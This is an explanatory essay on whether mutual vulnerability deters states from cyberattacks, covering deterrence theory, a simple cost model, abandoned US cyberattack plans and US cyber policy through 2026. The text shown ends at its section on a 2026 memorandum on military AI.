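# Whether mutual vulnerability restrains states from AI-enabled cyberattacks

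## What mutual vulnerability means and how it might restrain states

Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can seriously harm the other and both know it. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since about 2007, when cyberattacks disrupted Estonia's internet access for several weeks, they have argued over whether it also applies to cyberattacks. The states most capable of such attacks tend to run their own electricity, banking and transport on computers, so they have a lot to lose. Some strategists argue that this shared exposure restrains governments. Proponents of cyber persistence theory argue instead that connected states must compete constantly below the threshold of war, and that restraint only lets rivals gain an advantage. The dispute matters more now that AI systems can do a substantial part of an attacker's work.

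Both schools try to explain the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks when smaller ones happen every day. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, warned that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. That had not happened when the political scientist Joseph Nye took up the question in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), and Hurel and Mott wrote in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025) that there had still been no catastrophic nationwide cyberattack. States may have been showing restraint, which here means that a state could carry out an attack and would gain from it, but holds back because of what might follow. Or they may have had other reasons.

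### Kinds of operation

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to enter, alter, disrupt or damage another party's systems without permission. People call nearly all of these operations "attacks", from defacing a website to wrecking machinery, which causes a good deal of confusion. It helps to sort them by what they do to the target.

Cyber espionage means entering systems to copy information without disrupting them. In 2008 Chinese hackers broke into the presidential campaigns of Barack Obama and John McCain. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) classes this as passive intelligence collection. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later, for instance in a war. *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace* (Atkins, 2021) gives a possible example from 2016, when Russian operators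 got into the control rooms of the US power grid but did not cut the power.

A disruptive attack stops a system from working. In 2007, for example, after a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, floods of junk traffic overwhelmed Estonia's internet connections. A destructive attack wipes data or causes physical damage. The Shamoon virus, which many blamed on Iran, wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Stuxnet, which most analysts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked more than 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

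According to Nye, most serious intrusions are espionage. But a victim who finds an intruder often cannot tell whether the intruder came to collect information or to cause damage, because the same access allows both. This is one reason pre-positioning causes so much alarm. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, describe it as a latent threat, since the victim can understand what could happen later without the intruder saying anything.

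### The threshold of armed conflict, and attribution

The threshold of armed conflict is the level of harm at which a state would treat an operation as an armed attack and might respond with force. The United Nations Charter bans the use or threat of force but permits self-defence only against an armed attack, which is a higher bar. Whether an operation meets that bar depends on its consequences, not the tool used. On Nye's reading, a cyber operation would have to destroy property, or injure or kill people, to qualify.

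States have not agreed where that bar lies. Siebens and Pytlak point out that there is no shared test of scale and effects, so each victim decides for itself. Stuxnet, for example, destroyed a good deal of property, but Iran did not reply with force. Healey and Jervis found in 2020 that no state had replied with force to another state's cyberattack. The nearest publicly known case was an Israeli strike on a hacking cell of Hamas, which is not a state, and the Israelis gave enough warning for everyone to leave the building.

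Attribution means working out who carried out an operation, and with what confidence. Investigators combine technical traces with other intelligence, including reports from human sources. Intruders hinder this by routing traffic through servers in several countries, working through proxies and planting false clues. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

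Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree and asks whose belief counts. The defending government wants high confidence before it acts, so that a third party cannot trick it into hitting the wrong country. The attacker knows what it did but never knows how well it hid its identity. The public may demand proof that a government would rather keep secret. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the US claim that North Korea was responsible. The doubts shrank after a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks, but the leak exposed a sensitive source. Attribution also matters legally because, as Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, a state is legally responsible only for unlawful acts that others can attribute to it.

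### The argument for restraint, step by step

The argument that mutual vulnerability restrains states has five premises:

1. Each side can do the other serious harm.
2. Each side knows this.
3. The victim would identify the attacker.
4. The victim would answer.
5. The expected cost of that answer exceeds what the attacker would gain.

So the attacker holds back. Critics have gone after every one of these.

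Serious harm is hard to do through a network. The target may patch the flaw the attacker planned to use, the attacker may misunderstand how the network fits together, and the victim may recover quickly. Hurel and Mott add that cyber capabilities do far less damage than thermonuclear weapons, which makes the threat of cyber retaliation less frightening. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, replies that the victim can also retaliate with conventional forces or, in the last resort, nuclear weapons. In its 2011 cyber strategy, the White House reserved the right to use all necessary means. Blagden's reply is sound, but if states are deterred by the threat of military force, then the shared vulnerability of their networks is not what restrains them, and a well-armed state with few computers would deter its enemies just as effectively.

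Restraint through mutual vulnerability assumes that each side knows what the other can do, and this is where cyber capabilities differ most from nuclear weapons. A government can test a nuclear weapon or parade its missiles and still have a working arsenal. A cyber capability usually depends on a particular flaw in the target's software, and once the target sees the capability, it can find and fix the flaw. States therefore hide their cyber capabilities, which cannot deter adversaries who don't know about them.

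States can partly get around this problem. Edward Snowden's leaks gave the world a good idea of what American and British agencies could do, and Blagden notes that both governments then became less reticent about their capabilities. A reputation for capability can also partly substitute for demonstrating it. Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, cites the analyst Martin Libicki, who argued that if other countries believe Americans can do magic, "what we can actually do matters less for deterrence purposes". A state can also discover its own vulnerability without an enemy revealing it. In 1997 the US Joint Staff ran a surprise exercise, Eligible Receiver, which alarmed the military about the prospect of a debilitating attack on the country.

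Most of the early scepticism was about identifying attackers, because computer viruses generally can't be traced to their source the way missiles can. Nye replies that an attacker who cannot be sure of staying hidden has to consider the risk of exposure. Blagden goes further, arguing that an attacker has to reveal what it wants in order to coerce anyone, and that the victim can then punish that interest without knowing exactly who struck. For example, after an anonymous attack from somewhere in NATO, Russia could target something that all NATO members value. Blagden accepts that this might hurt innocent states. It also offers little against an intruder who only wants data and makes no demand.

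When there are many possible attackers, doubt about who is responsible can cause one attacker's aggression to encourage others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who sees only a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then become more aggressive too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga gave the example that once Americans expect Russian hacking, China or even France can hack them and let Russia take the blame. Better forensics do not always strengthen deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms does, but pursuing too much certainty can weaken it, because a defender who waits for near-proof will seldom retaliate.

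Even a victim who knows the culprit may do very little. Blagden lists the attacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco in 2012 and on Sony in 2014, all of which went ahead against much stronger opponents who could name the attacker. Siebens and Pytlak blame policymakers who will not accept the drawbacks of imposing penalties that would hurt. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* adds that cyberattacks work indirectly and often serve several purposes, so a government may know who did it and still struggle to decide how much harm to hold them responsible for. Blagden replies that victims become more resolved as the damage grows. Sony was a crude, low-damage attack, so we can infer little from the weak response to it about what would follow a deadly blackout. That is reasonable, but the most important claim is untested because no such blackout has happened.

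The last premise assumes that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Soesanto doubts that they all do this in the same way, or that they always do it, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards may accept risks that its foreign ministry would not. Still, governments do sometimes weigh the costs, and the cautious side can win. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell off dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A more serious worry is that the costs and benefits themselves change. Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have tended to calm disputes in peacetime, but they expect the same capabilities to encourage escalation in an acute crisis.

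### Nye's four mechanisms

Nye (2022), in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, calls it simplistic to conclude that deterrence does not work in cyberspace. He describes four mechanisms that can prevent hostile acts: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms, so retaliation is only one reason for a state to hold back. He also thinks the nuclear comparison has misled people about what success looks like. The United States has aimed to prevent any use of nuclear weapons, but much hostile activity online is closer to crime, which governments try to reduce without expecting to abolish it.

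Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to harm the actor in return, by cyber or other means. The five premises above describe this mechanism. Nye expects it to play a smaller role against cyberattacks than against nuclear weapons, mainly because cyberattackers are numerous and hard to identify.

Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A defender can harden its systems, waste the intruder's time, or recover so fast that the attack achieves little, all without knowing who the intruder is. Nye concedes that some intruders from a major power's military or intelligence agencies will get through most defences. Soesanto finds no correlation in the available data between spending on cybersecurity and the number of breaches, and thinks denial works best for a country like North Korea, which has little online to attack.

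Entanglement refers to ties of trade, finance and shared technology that make an attack on another state hurt the attacker too. The Chinese central bank raised this kind of objection in 2009. If China blacked out the American grid, the damage to the US economy would hurt China even if the US did not retaliate. North Korea would be hurt much less because it has few such ties.

Soesanto rejects this mechanism outright. He points out that allies spy on each other. He also cites the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. About a month later, according to a US indictment, Chinese hackers planted malware at an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey. But theft does not damage anything the thief depends on, so these cases are weak evidence about whether entanglement would prevent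 a blackout. His example of Triton is stronger, because this malware could disable the safety systems of a Saudi refinery. Someone deployed it in 2017, while Moscow was cultivating good relations with Riyadh, and the security firm FireEye linked it to a Russian government institute.

Norms work through reputation, because a state that breaks a widely shared rule loses standing if others can identify it. Nye thinks rules against particular targets are more promising than rules against particular weapons, because the same program can be harmless or harmful depending on who runs it. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts backed limits on attacking certain civilian targets. There has been little enforcement. Soesanto knew of only one hacking group that vanished entirely after exposure, and an anonymous group of private researchers, not a government, had exposed it.

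### A simple model

The punishment argument fits into one line. A state attacks if

B > p × q × C

where B is the gain from the attack, p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, q is the chance that the victim then answers, and C is the harm the answer would do. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Operation | B | p | q | C | Expected cost | Result |
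|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe attack | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | Holds back |
| Severe attack, better disguise | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | Attacks |
| Severe attack, higher stakes | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 16 | Attacks |
| Espionage | 5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.64 | Goes ahead |

In the first row, the attacker holds back because it would gain 10 but expects to lose 16. It would attack if the chance of identification were halved or if the gain doubled, as it might in a war.

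Nye's other mechanisms affect different parts of the calculation. Denial lowers B, because the attack is less likely to work. The reputational cost of breaking a norm depends on p but not on q, since others can think worse of an attacker whether or not the victim retaliates. Entanglement adds a cost that depends on neither, because damaging a trading partner hurts the attacker's own economy even if the attack stays secret. Suppose the well-disguised attacker in the second row would also do 5 worth of damage to its own economy. Its total expected cost would rise from 8 to 13, and it would no longer attack.

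C also has to be harm beyond what the state would suffer anyway. Atkins lists reassurance among the conditions for deterrence by punishment, meaning that the other side must believe it will be left alone if it doesn't attack. A state already under heavy attack has much less to lose by striking.

### Why lesser attacks continue

The espionage row has an expected cost of only 0.64 because a response is so unlikely. Siebens and Pytlak explain that governments rarely punish spying severely because they spy too and do not want the same penalties in return. The same calculation therefore leads the state in the model to spy constantly and never attack the power grid.

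Cold War theorists described a stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that both fear the worst kind of conflict can each feel safe enough to try lesser kinds, trusting the other not to escalate. Nye quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's version for cyberspace: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) observes that states in such conflicts deliberately hold back. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) argues that low-level conflict can even be a sign of successful deterrence, if the challenger chose limited aggression because it takes the threat of escalation seriously.

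Almost any record fits this reading. If both quiet and a steady stream of attacks show that deterrence works, then nothing could count against the theory. It becomes testable only if it predicts a ceiling, with attacks stopping at roughly the level where the victim would respond. Healey and Jervis think the ceiling has been rising. Hackers took documents from American presidential campaigns in 2008 and kept them. In 2016 Russia used this old technique more boldly, releasing stolen emails to influence the election. States can escalate a long way through a series of small steps, each too minor to provoke a serious response.

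### Look-alikes of restraint

In 2021, Atkins saw signs of restraint in the fact that the lights were still on in New York, Russian gas pipelines still operated, and aircraft still moved through Beijing's airport. These may be signs of restraint, but the absence of an attack can have several other explanations.

A state that did not launch a cyberattack may have been unable to carry it out. Access to a well-defended system can take a long time to build, and Healey and Jervis cite research suggesting that capabilities may not be ready in a sudden crisis. The state may have had little to gain, in which case, as Siebens and Pytlak say, there was nothing to deter. It may have been saving its access for a war, since using it would reveal the flaw it relied on and let the victim fix it. Or its lawyers or leaders may have thought the attack illegal or wrong. This last reason overlaps with Nye's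 norms. A government that spares hospitals to protect its reputation is restrained by the possible consequences of an attack, unlike one that spares them out of conviction.

Each explanation should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Inability | No access to the target, no working tool in time, or failed attempts |
| Little to gain | No sign that leaders wanted the effect, or they got it more easily by other means |
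| Saving access for a war | The state maintains its access in peacetime and uses it when war begins |
| Legal or moral limits | Officials object on those grounds, and the state spares weak opponents as well as strong ones |
| Fear of retaliation | Officials discuss the likely answer, and the state attacks opponents who cannot hit back |
| Fear of damage to its own systems or economy | Planners worry about spread or lost trade, even when they expect to stay hidden |

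Such evidence is scarce. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a Dutch think tank's study of how people misjudge deterrence, lists "the dog that didn't bark" among the common errors. Lupovici (2021), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark, the Dog That Did Bark*, notes that secrecy makes both the failures and the successes of cyber deterrence hard to identify. Blagden concludes that empirical studies will tend to understate deterrence because they cover only attacks that happened. He may be right, but many attacks would also be absent because states lacked the ability or the interest to carry them out.

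Comparing pairs of states partly avoids this problem. Nye recalls that in the Second World War the threat of retaliation deterred Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States, while Japan used them against the Chinese. The United States and China can do each other great damage with cyberattacks, but the balance is less even between Russia and Ukraine, between the United States and Iran, and between a major power and a small state. If mutual vulnerability restrains states, the worst attacks should fall on victims who can do little in return.

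## Cyberattacks the United States planned and did not carry out

Abandoned plans are the most direct evidence of restraint, because officials usually argue before they abandon an attack, and sometimes the argument becomes public. Known American examples include a 2003 plan to attack Iraq's banks, a 2011 proposal to disable Libya's air defences, options for punishing Russia over the 2016 election, and Nitro Zeus, a contingency plan against Iran.

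The reasons on record fall into five groups: fear of retaliation, fear that the damage would spread to American or allied systems, fear of setting a precedent, doubt that the attack would work, and lack of time or legal authority. Only the first two count as mutual vulnerability. Fear of setting a precedent is related, since governments worry about precedents partly because their own networks are exposed. But that harm would come later and from other countries, even if the target could never retaliate.

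### Iraq's banks, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American military officials planned to attack the country's financial network in the opening phase of the air campaign to cut off Saddam Hussein's supply of cash. *Cyber War Against Iraq* (Smith, 2003) reports that the Air Force's information warfare planners rejected the idea.

The United States seems to have held back mainly because officials feared the damage would spread. In 2009 the New York Times reported that they had worried about financial havoc reaching Europe and perhaps the United States. Security experts interviewed in *Cyber War Could Cause Global Collateral Damage* (Goldman, 2009) thought the worry was justified.

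In the second week of the war, Fisher (2003) gave a longer list of objections to cyberattacks on Iraq in *Cyber-War Tools Still on the Shelf*. Officials and outside experts questioned whether such attacks were legal and what precedent they would set. Mark Rasch, a security executive who had worked with the government on the subject, said nobody knew whether an attack could disable banking or communications without affecting anything else. Knocking out Iraq's telephone networks might also have hampered the Americans after the fighting.

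Officials also feared retaliation from Iraq and from sympathisers and anti-war protesters around the world. This was a strange reason for restraint. The United States was about to invade Iraq anyway, so sparing its banks gave Saddam no reason to hold back, and nobody could bargain with protesters. Steve Durst, who had co-founded a security software company, told Fisher he doubted that anyone would leave American networks alone because America had shown restraint. Fear that the effects would spread made more sense as a reason, because spread doesn't depend on anyone choosing to retaliate.

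The United States went ahead with a conventional invasion, so it was plainly willing to harm Iraq. It was also willing to use cyberattacks there. Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) recounts that in May 2007 President Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, to attack the mobile phones and computers that Iraqi insurgents were using to plan roadside bombings. Neither Saddam's government nor the insurgents could do much to American networks in return. The obvious difference between the targets is that a banking system is connected to other countries' banks, while the insurgents' devices were a much narrower target.

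### Libya's air defences, 2011

In 2011, before the air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces, American officials considered breaking into Libyan government networks to cut the links between early-warning radars and the missiles threatening NATO aircraft. The New York Times first reported this that October, and two defence officials confirmed it to the news agency AFP for *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011). One of them said the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger", so the attack may have been just one of many options.

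According to the Times, officials feared giving Russia or China a precedent and doubted that the attack could be ready at such short notice. They also could not agree on whether the president needed to involve Congress under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep American forces in hostilities without Congress's approval.

In Brookings' *Quick Thoughts on the U.S. Government's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith did not think a taboo against cyberattacks still existed. He pointed to Stuxnet, Israel's reported shutdown of Syrian air defences through their computers, and Russia's wartime flooding of Georgian networks. He acknowledged that an attack on Libya might have sped up an existing arms race. Writing for the Hoover Institution, Goldsmith was also puzzled by the legal objection, since the government switched to airstrikes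 that would have had the same effect on the air defences.

Libya had very little ability to retaliate through American networks, and the reported objections were not about what Libya might do. If mutual vulnerability were the main restraint on the United States, this cyberattack should have been one of the easiest to approve. Officials rejected it, partly because they could bomb the radars and missiles instead.

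### Russia, 2016

The record is much fuller on Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and began releasing them through online fronts in June. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* quotes by name the officials who debated the response, although censors removed some passages about options the administration rejected.

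That June, the White House asked its cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, for possible responses. He and Celeste Wallander, the National Security Council's senior director for Russia, came up with a counteroffensive. Mediaite's *Susan Rice Reportedly Told Staffers Planning Cyber Counterstrike On Putin in 2016*, drawing on a book by Michael Isikoff and David Corn, describes one proposal, in which the NSA would send automated traffic to Russian media websites until they went down. In late August Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told Daniel to "knock it off", and his team had to stand down. Daniel later testified that the team kept working on defence and put its other activities on hold.

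Rice said she gave the order to preserve secrecy, although it looks like restraint. She was limiting talks to a few cabinet-level officials, and Daniel, who was not part of them, had circulated his options widely. The Senate committee found the order consistent with her wish to keep the group small.

Fear of retaliation did matter inside that small group. Its members discussed punishing Russia before the election, but Rice testified that they decided against it because it might provoke further interference. She said they did not want to "preemptively poke the hornet's nest". Officials did not know how deeply Russia could get into state election systems, and some thought Moscow might respond to punishment by changing votes or vote totals. Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, worried that altered voter registrations could cause chaos at polling stations.

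Emails that the ODNI (2025), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, released in support of a disputed political claim slightly complicate this account. In late August 2016, Homeland Security analysts saw no indication that Russia planned to manipulate the vote count. But they were assessing Russia's existing plans, while Rice and her colleagues worried about what Russia would do if the United States punished it. An FBI analyst also pointed out that a small change in one swing county could decide a very close election.

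The Senate committee listed other reasons to wait: the bitter campaign, the worry that public warnings would undermine confidence in the vote, slow attribution, and the time needed to prepare options. In Frontline's interview *David Sanger*, the New York Times correspondent said President Obama was cautious because he expected Hillary Clinton to win, did not want to look partisan, and thought he could deal with the matter quietly. Sanger did not include fear of retaliation among these reasons. Officials who later had to defend their inaction may have found it easier to talk about protecting the election than about misjudging who would win it.

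Before the election, the administration relied on warnings and on helping states secure their voting systems. Obama confronted Vladimir Putin in person on 5 September, and in October he sent a letter threatening economic consequences greater than any Russia had seen. Putin denied everything in his reply and mentioned that Russia was still a nuclear power. Rice and her deputy, Avril Haines, believed the warnings had helped to deter Russia from doing more. They may have been right, but the Senate committee found that Russian military intelligence was still probing county election websites in October. Days before the vote, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials and organisations in Florida.

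Officials told the committee that once the election was over, fear of further meddling no longer constrained them. They still did not launch a large cyberattack, which suggests that this fear was not the only obstacle. Instead, in December, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on nine organisations and individuals. He also authorised some covert cyber measures, according to Washington Post reporting discussed in World Politics Review's *What Obama’s Response to Russian Election Interference Really Reveals*. But the Pentagon and the NSA worried that cyber operations would reveal methods they wanted to hide from Russia.

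Fear of retaliation therefore explains the delay better than it explains why no large cyberattack followed. Russia could still have retaliated against something other than the election, but the recorded objections were no longer about retaliation. Entanglement also mattered, though more for sanctions than for hacking. The Treasury told Rice's group that the remaining economic measures strong enough to hurt Russia would also hurt the United States or its European allies.

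In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. emptywheel's *The Preferred Anti-Obama Russian Hack Story Remains Silent on Shadow Brokers* criticises two of the best-known accounts, one by Isikoff and Corn and the other by the Washington Post, for leaving this out. The leak would have given the agency good reason to protect its remaining tools, but whether it influenced the White House is unknown.

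### Nitro Zeus

Nitro Zeus, a plan to cripple Iran's air defences, communications and key parts of its power grid, was far more ambitious than the options for Russia. According to Reuters' *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed* (2016), the Pentagon wanted to assure Obama that he had alternatives to war if talks over Iran's nuclear programme failed and Iran moved against the United States. SC Magazine reported that planning began as early as 2009. Another option was to put a computer worm into the underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow.

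The administration reportedly put Nitro Zeus on hold because it reached a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015. In the simple model, B fell, because the United States had much less to gain from blacking out a country that had just agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The planners knew the attack could cause collateral damage, since they had to get into several networks at once, but this was a risk for them to manage and not the reported reason for shelving the plan.

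The Conversation's *Cyberwar is here to stay* describes how US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had already placed hidden code in Iranian networks for Nitro Zeus, a planned cyberattack on Iran. Leaving the code unused is consistent with two explanations other than restraint, that the United States had little to gain from an attack or that it was saving its access for a war. Nitro Zeus would be evidence of restraint only if diplomacy had failed and Obama had still refused to use it.

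### How much each reason counted

The table gives a rough judgement of how much weight each reason carried. "Not reported" means the public accounts used here do not give it as a reason.

| Reason | Iraq 2003 | Libya 2011 | Russia 2016 | Nitro Zeus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Minor | Not reported | Major before the election, less afterwards | Not reported |
| Spread to American or allied systems | Major | Not reported | Limited sanctions, not cyber options | A planning risk |
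| Precedent | Minor | Major | Not reported | Not reported |
| Doubt that it would work | Some, over precision | Some, over readiness | Some | Not reported |
| Time or authority | Some, over legality | Major | Major before the election | Not reported |
| Other | Harm to post-war operations | Airstrikes could do the job | Looking partisan, exposing secret methods | The nuclear deal |

Mutual vulnerability was a major reason for restraint in two of the four cases. With Iraq, officials feared damage to a financial system that America and its allies shared. With Russia, they feared deliberate retaliation. Russia was the most capable of the four opponents in cyberspace, so the theory would predict the most fear of retaliation there. Iranian hackers had shown that they could disrupt American banks, but the nuclear deal came before Obama had to decide whether to use Nitro Zeus. Libya counts against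 the theory, because the United States held back even though Libya could do almost nothing in return.

### Problems with the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to one newspaper, the New York Times. Reuters, SC Magazine and other outlets that covered Nitro Zeus were repeating the Times, so their agreement adds little. Officials who describe an attack they chose not to launch also advertise that they could have launched it. Only the Russian case has extensive testimony from named people, and they were explaining decisions that their critics considered a failure. Five Republican senators wrote in an addendum to the Senate committee's report that the constraints had not ruled out a strong response.

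The United States also gave up fairly little by holding back. Its air force could destroy Libya's radars, and its army could overthrow Saddam without a cyberattack on Iraq's banks. A weaker state without such alternatives might accept more risk. There is no comparable public record of cyberattacks that Russia, China or Iran planned and then dropped, so these cases cannot show whether the same fears restrain America's rivals.

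All four decisions came before 2018, when Washington loosened its rules for offensive cyber operations and made some of the old objections over authority easier to overcome. Political considerations can still stop an operation. In 2025 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Cyber Command had received orders to halt all planning against Russia, including offensive action. Zero Day's *Did Trump Admin Order U.S. Cyber Command and CISA to Stand Down* recounts that The Record linked the order to the White House's efforts to improve relations with Moscow. The Pentagon denied there had been any such order.

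## The American policy of continuous cyber operations since 2018

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, a doctrine of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace, below the threshold of armed conflict, instead of waiting to respond to attacks. The White House also made such operations easier to approve that year. The doctrine rests on cyber persistence theory, developed by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. Harknett had already worked inside the institution that adopted it, as the first scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA.

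### The theory step by step

The theory starts from the interconnection of computer networks. A hacker in one country can reach connected networks in any other at any time, with no equivalent of the land border that can keep two armies apart for years. The theorists call this constant contact. *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2022) summarises their conclusion that rivals in constant contact, without the usual protection of sovereignty, cannot rely on deterrence to keep each other out.

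Intruders also always have vulnerabilities to exploit. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its data or its users. Companies keep releasing new software and people keep making mistakes, so fixing one flaw still leaves an intruder with others to try.

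States mostly use these flaws for exploitation, which means gaining an advantage directly from someone else's weakness. Deterrence theory instead deals with coercion, in which one side threatens the other to influence its decisions. A spy who copies a fighter aircraft's design makes no threat and needs no decision from the victim. One theft seldom changes the balance of power, but many together might.

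A state that waits to be attacked before deciding whether to punish therefore lets its rivals accumulate gains. Fischerkeller and Harknett want it to keep the initiative instead, by anticipating how rivals will exploit its weaknesses while looking for ways to exploit theirs. A government can do this by hacking back, but also by fixing a flaw before an intruder finds it.

The last step is meant to explain why this activity does not run out of control. The theorists borrow the idea of tacit bargaining from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied Cold War strategy. Rivals can settle on limits through what they do, without negotiating, and they find those limits partly by overstepping them. Suppose one state steals files and its rival tolerates it, but when the first state shuts down a hospital, the rival wrecks the first state's servers. If the first state then goes back to stealing files,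 both have learned roughly where the limit is. The theorists call the result "agreed competition".

### Where the theorists still accept deterrence

Fischerkeller and Harknett still want to keep deterrence for military crises and armed conflict, and they accept that it seems to prevent cyberattacks serious enough to count as armed attacks. They credit this to cross-domain deterrence, in which a state threatens to answer a cyberattack by other means, such as military force. The United States already has plenty of conventional weapons for this purpose, so they think using cyber capabilities for it too is a waste.

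Fischerkeller and Harknett think deterrence has failed below that level, for two reasons. The first is that American governments deliberately left their limits vague. In 2011, when reporters asked what would count as an act of cyberwar, William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, saw "some value in keeping it somewhat ambiguous, as a deterrent". Fischerkeller and Harknett cite Schelling's warning that vague commitments invite small probes and gradual erosion. The second reason is that the penalties were too light. The United States imposed sanctions, indicted hackers, accused governments in public and occasionally launched a cyber operation of its own. All of these harmed the attacker somewhat, but in the simple model B stayed larger than p × q × C. Fischerkeller and Harknett also do not expect the harm to add up over time, because adversaries adapt to sanctions and find ways around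 them.

Lonergan and Montgomery think this policy gives up on deterrence too early. Both worked for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which recommended an updated strategy of "layered cyber deterrence" in 2020. They argue that deterrence is possible in cyberspace under some conditions, and that near-constant offensive operations cannot deal with every kind of attacker.

Both schools accept that fear of retaliation prevents the worst attacks, but Fischerkeller and Harknett attribute that fear to American military power rather than to the prospect of a cyberattack in return.

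### From theory to policy

In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon called its version of persistent engagement "defend forward", meaning that American forces would disrupt hostile activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. Around the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. Two years earlier, Susan Rice had told the officials preparing similar options to stand down.

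A directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is classified. The law firm Wiley explains in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) that the memorandum delegated authority in order to speed up Cyber Command's offensive operations. According to PubKGroup, a news service for government contractors, it let the Pentagon start operations without asking the White House. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum. The second Trump administration planned to review it again while carrying out its new cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

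The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy kept "defend forward" but concluded from experience that cyber capabilities deter very little when a state holds them in reserve or uses them in isolation, and that they work better alongside other instruments of power. This counts against the view that the threat of a cyberattack in return is what restrains states.

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the national strategy the White House released in March, is more aggressive in tone. The administration promises to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks, to erode their capabilities, and to use every instrument of national power to impose heavier consequences for aggression. It also says it will not limit its responses to cyberspace. The plan to stop intruders early is persistent engagement, but the plan to punish them until they give up is deterrence by punishment, which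 Fischerkeller and Harknett thought could not work below the threshold of armed conflict. The administration has not explained how the two approaches fit together.

Analysts disagree about how new the Trump administration's cyber strategy is. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds a precedent in earlier policy for each of its six parts, whereas *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption as a major departure. On offensive operations, there seems to have been more continuity than change since 2018. There are few concrete steps to judge by, and CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* notes that much of the implementation plan is classified. The Pentagon has also been preparing its own strategy to replace the 2023 one. At the start of September, DiMolfetta's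 *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a plan built around offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

The need for permission is no longer the only limit on American cyber operations. In September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, said that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). According to an analysis for the American think tank CFR, Cyber Command probably could not support a war and speed up its separate disruption campaigns at the same time. The United States may therefore forgo some attacks because it has too few trained people, which looks the same as restraint from the outside.

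### What the 2026 rules allow

Two presidential memorandums from 2026 deal with AI and with private companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful and protecting civil liberties. The government must also make sure that no company can, without federal approval, switch off or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on.

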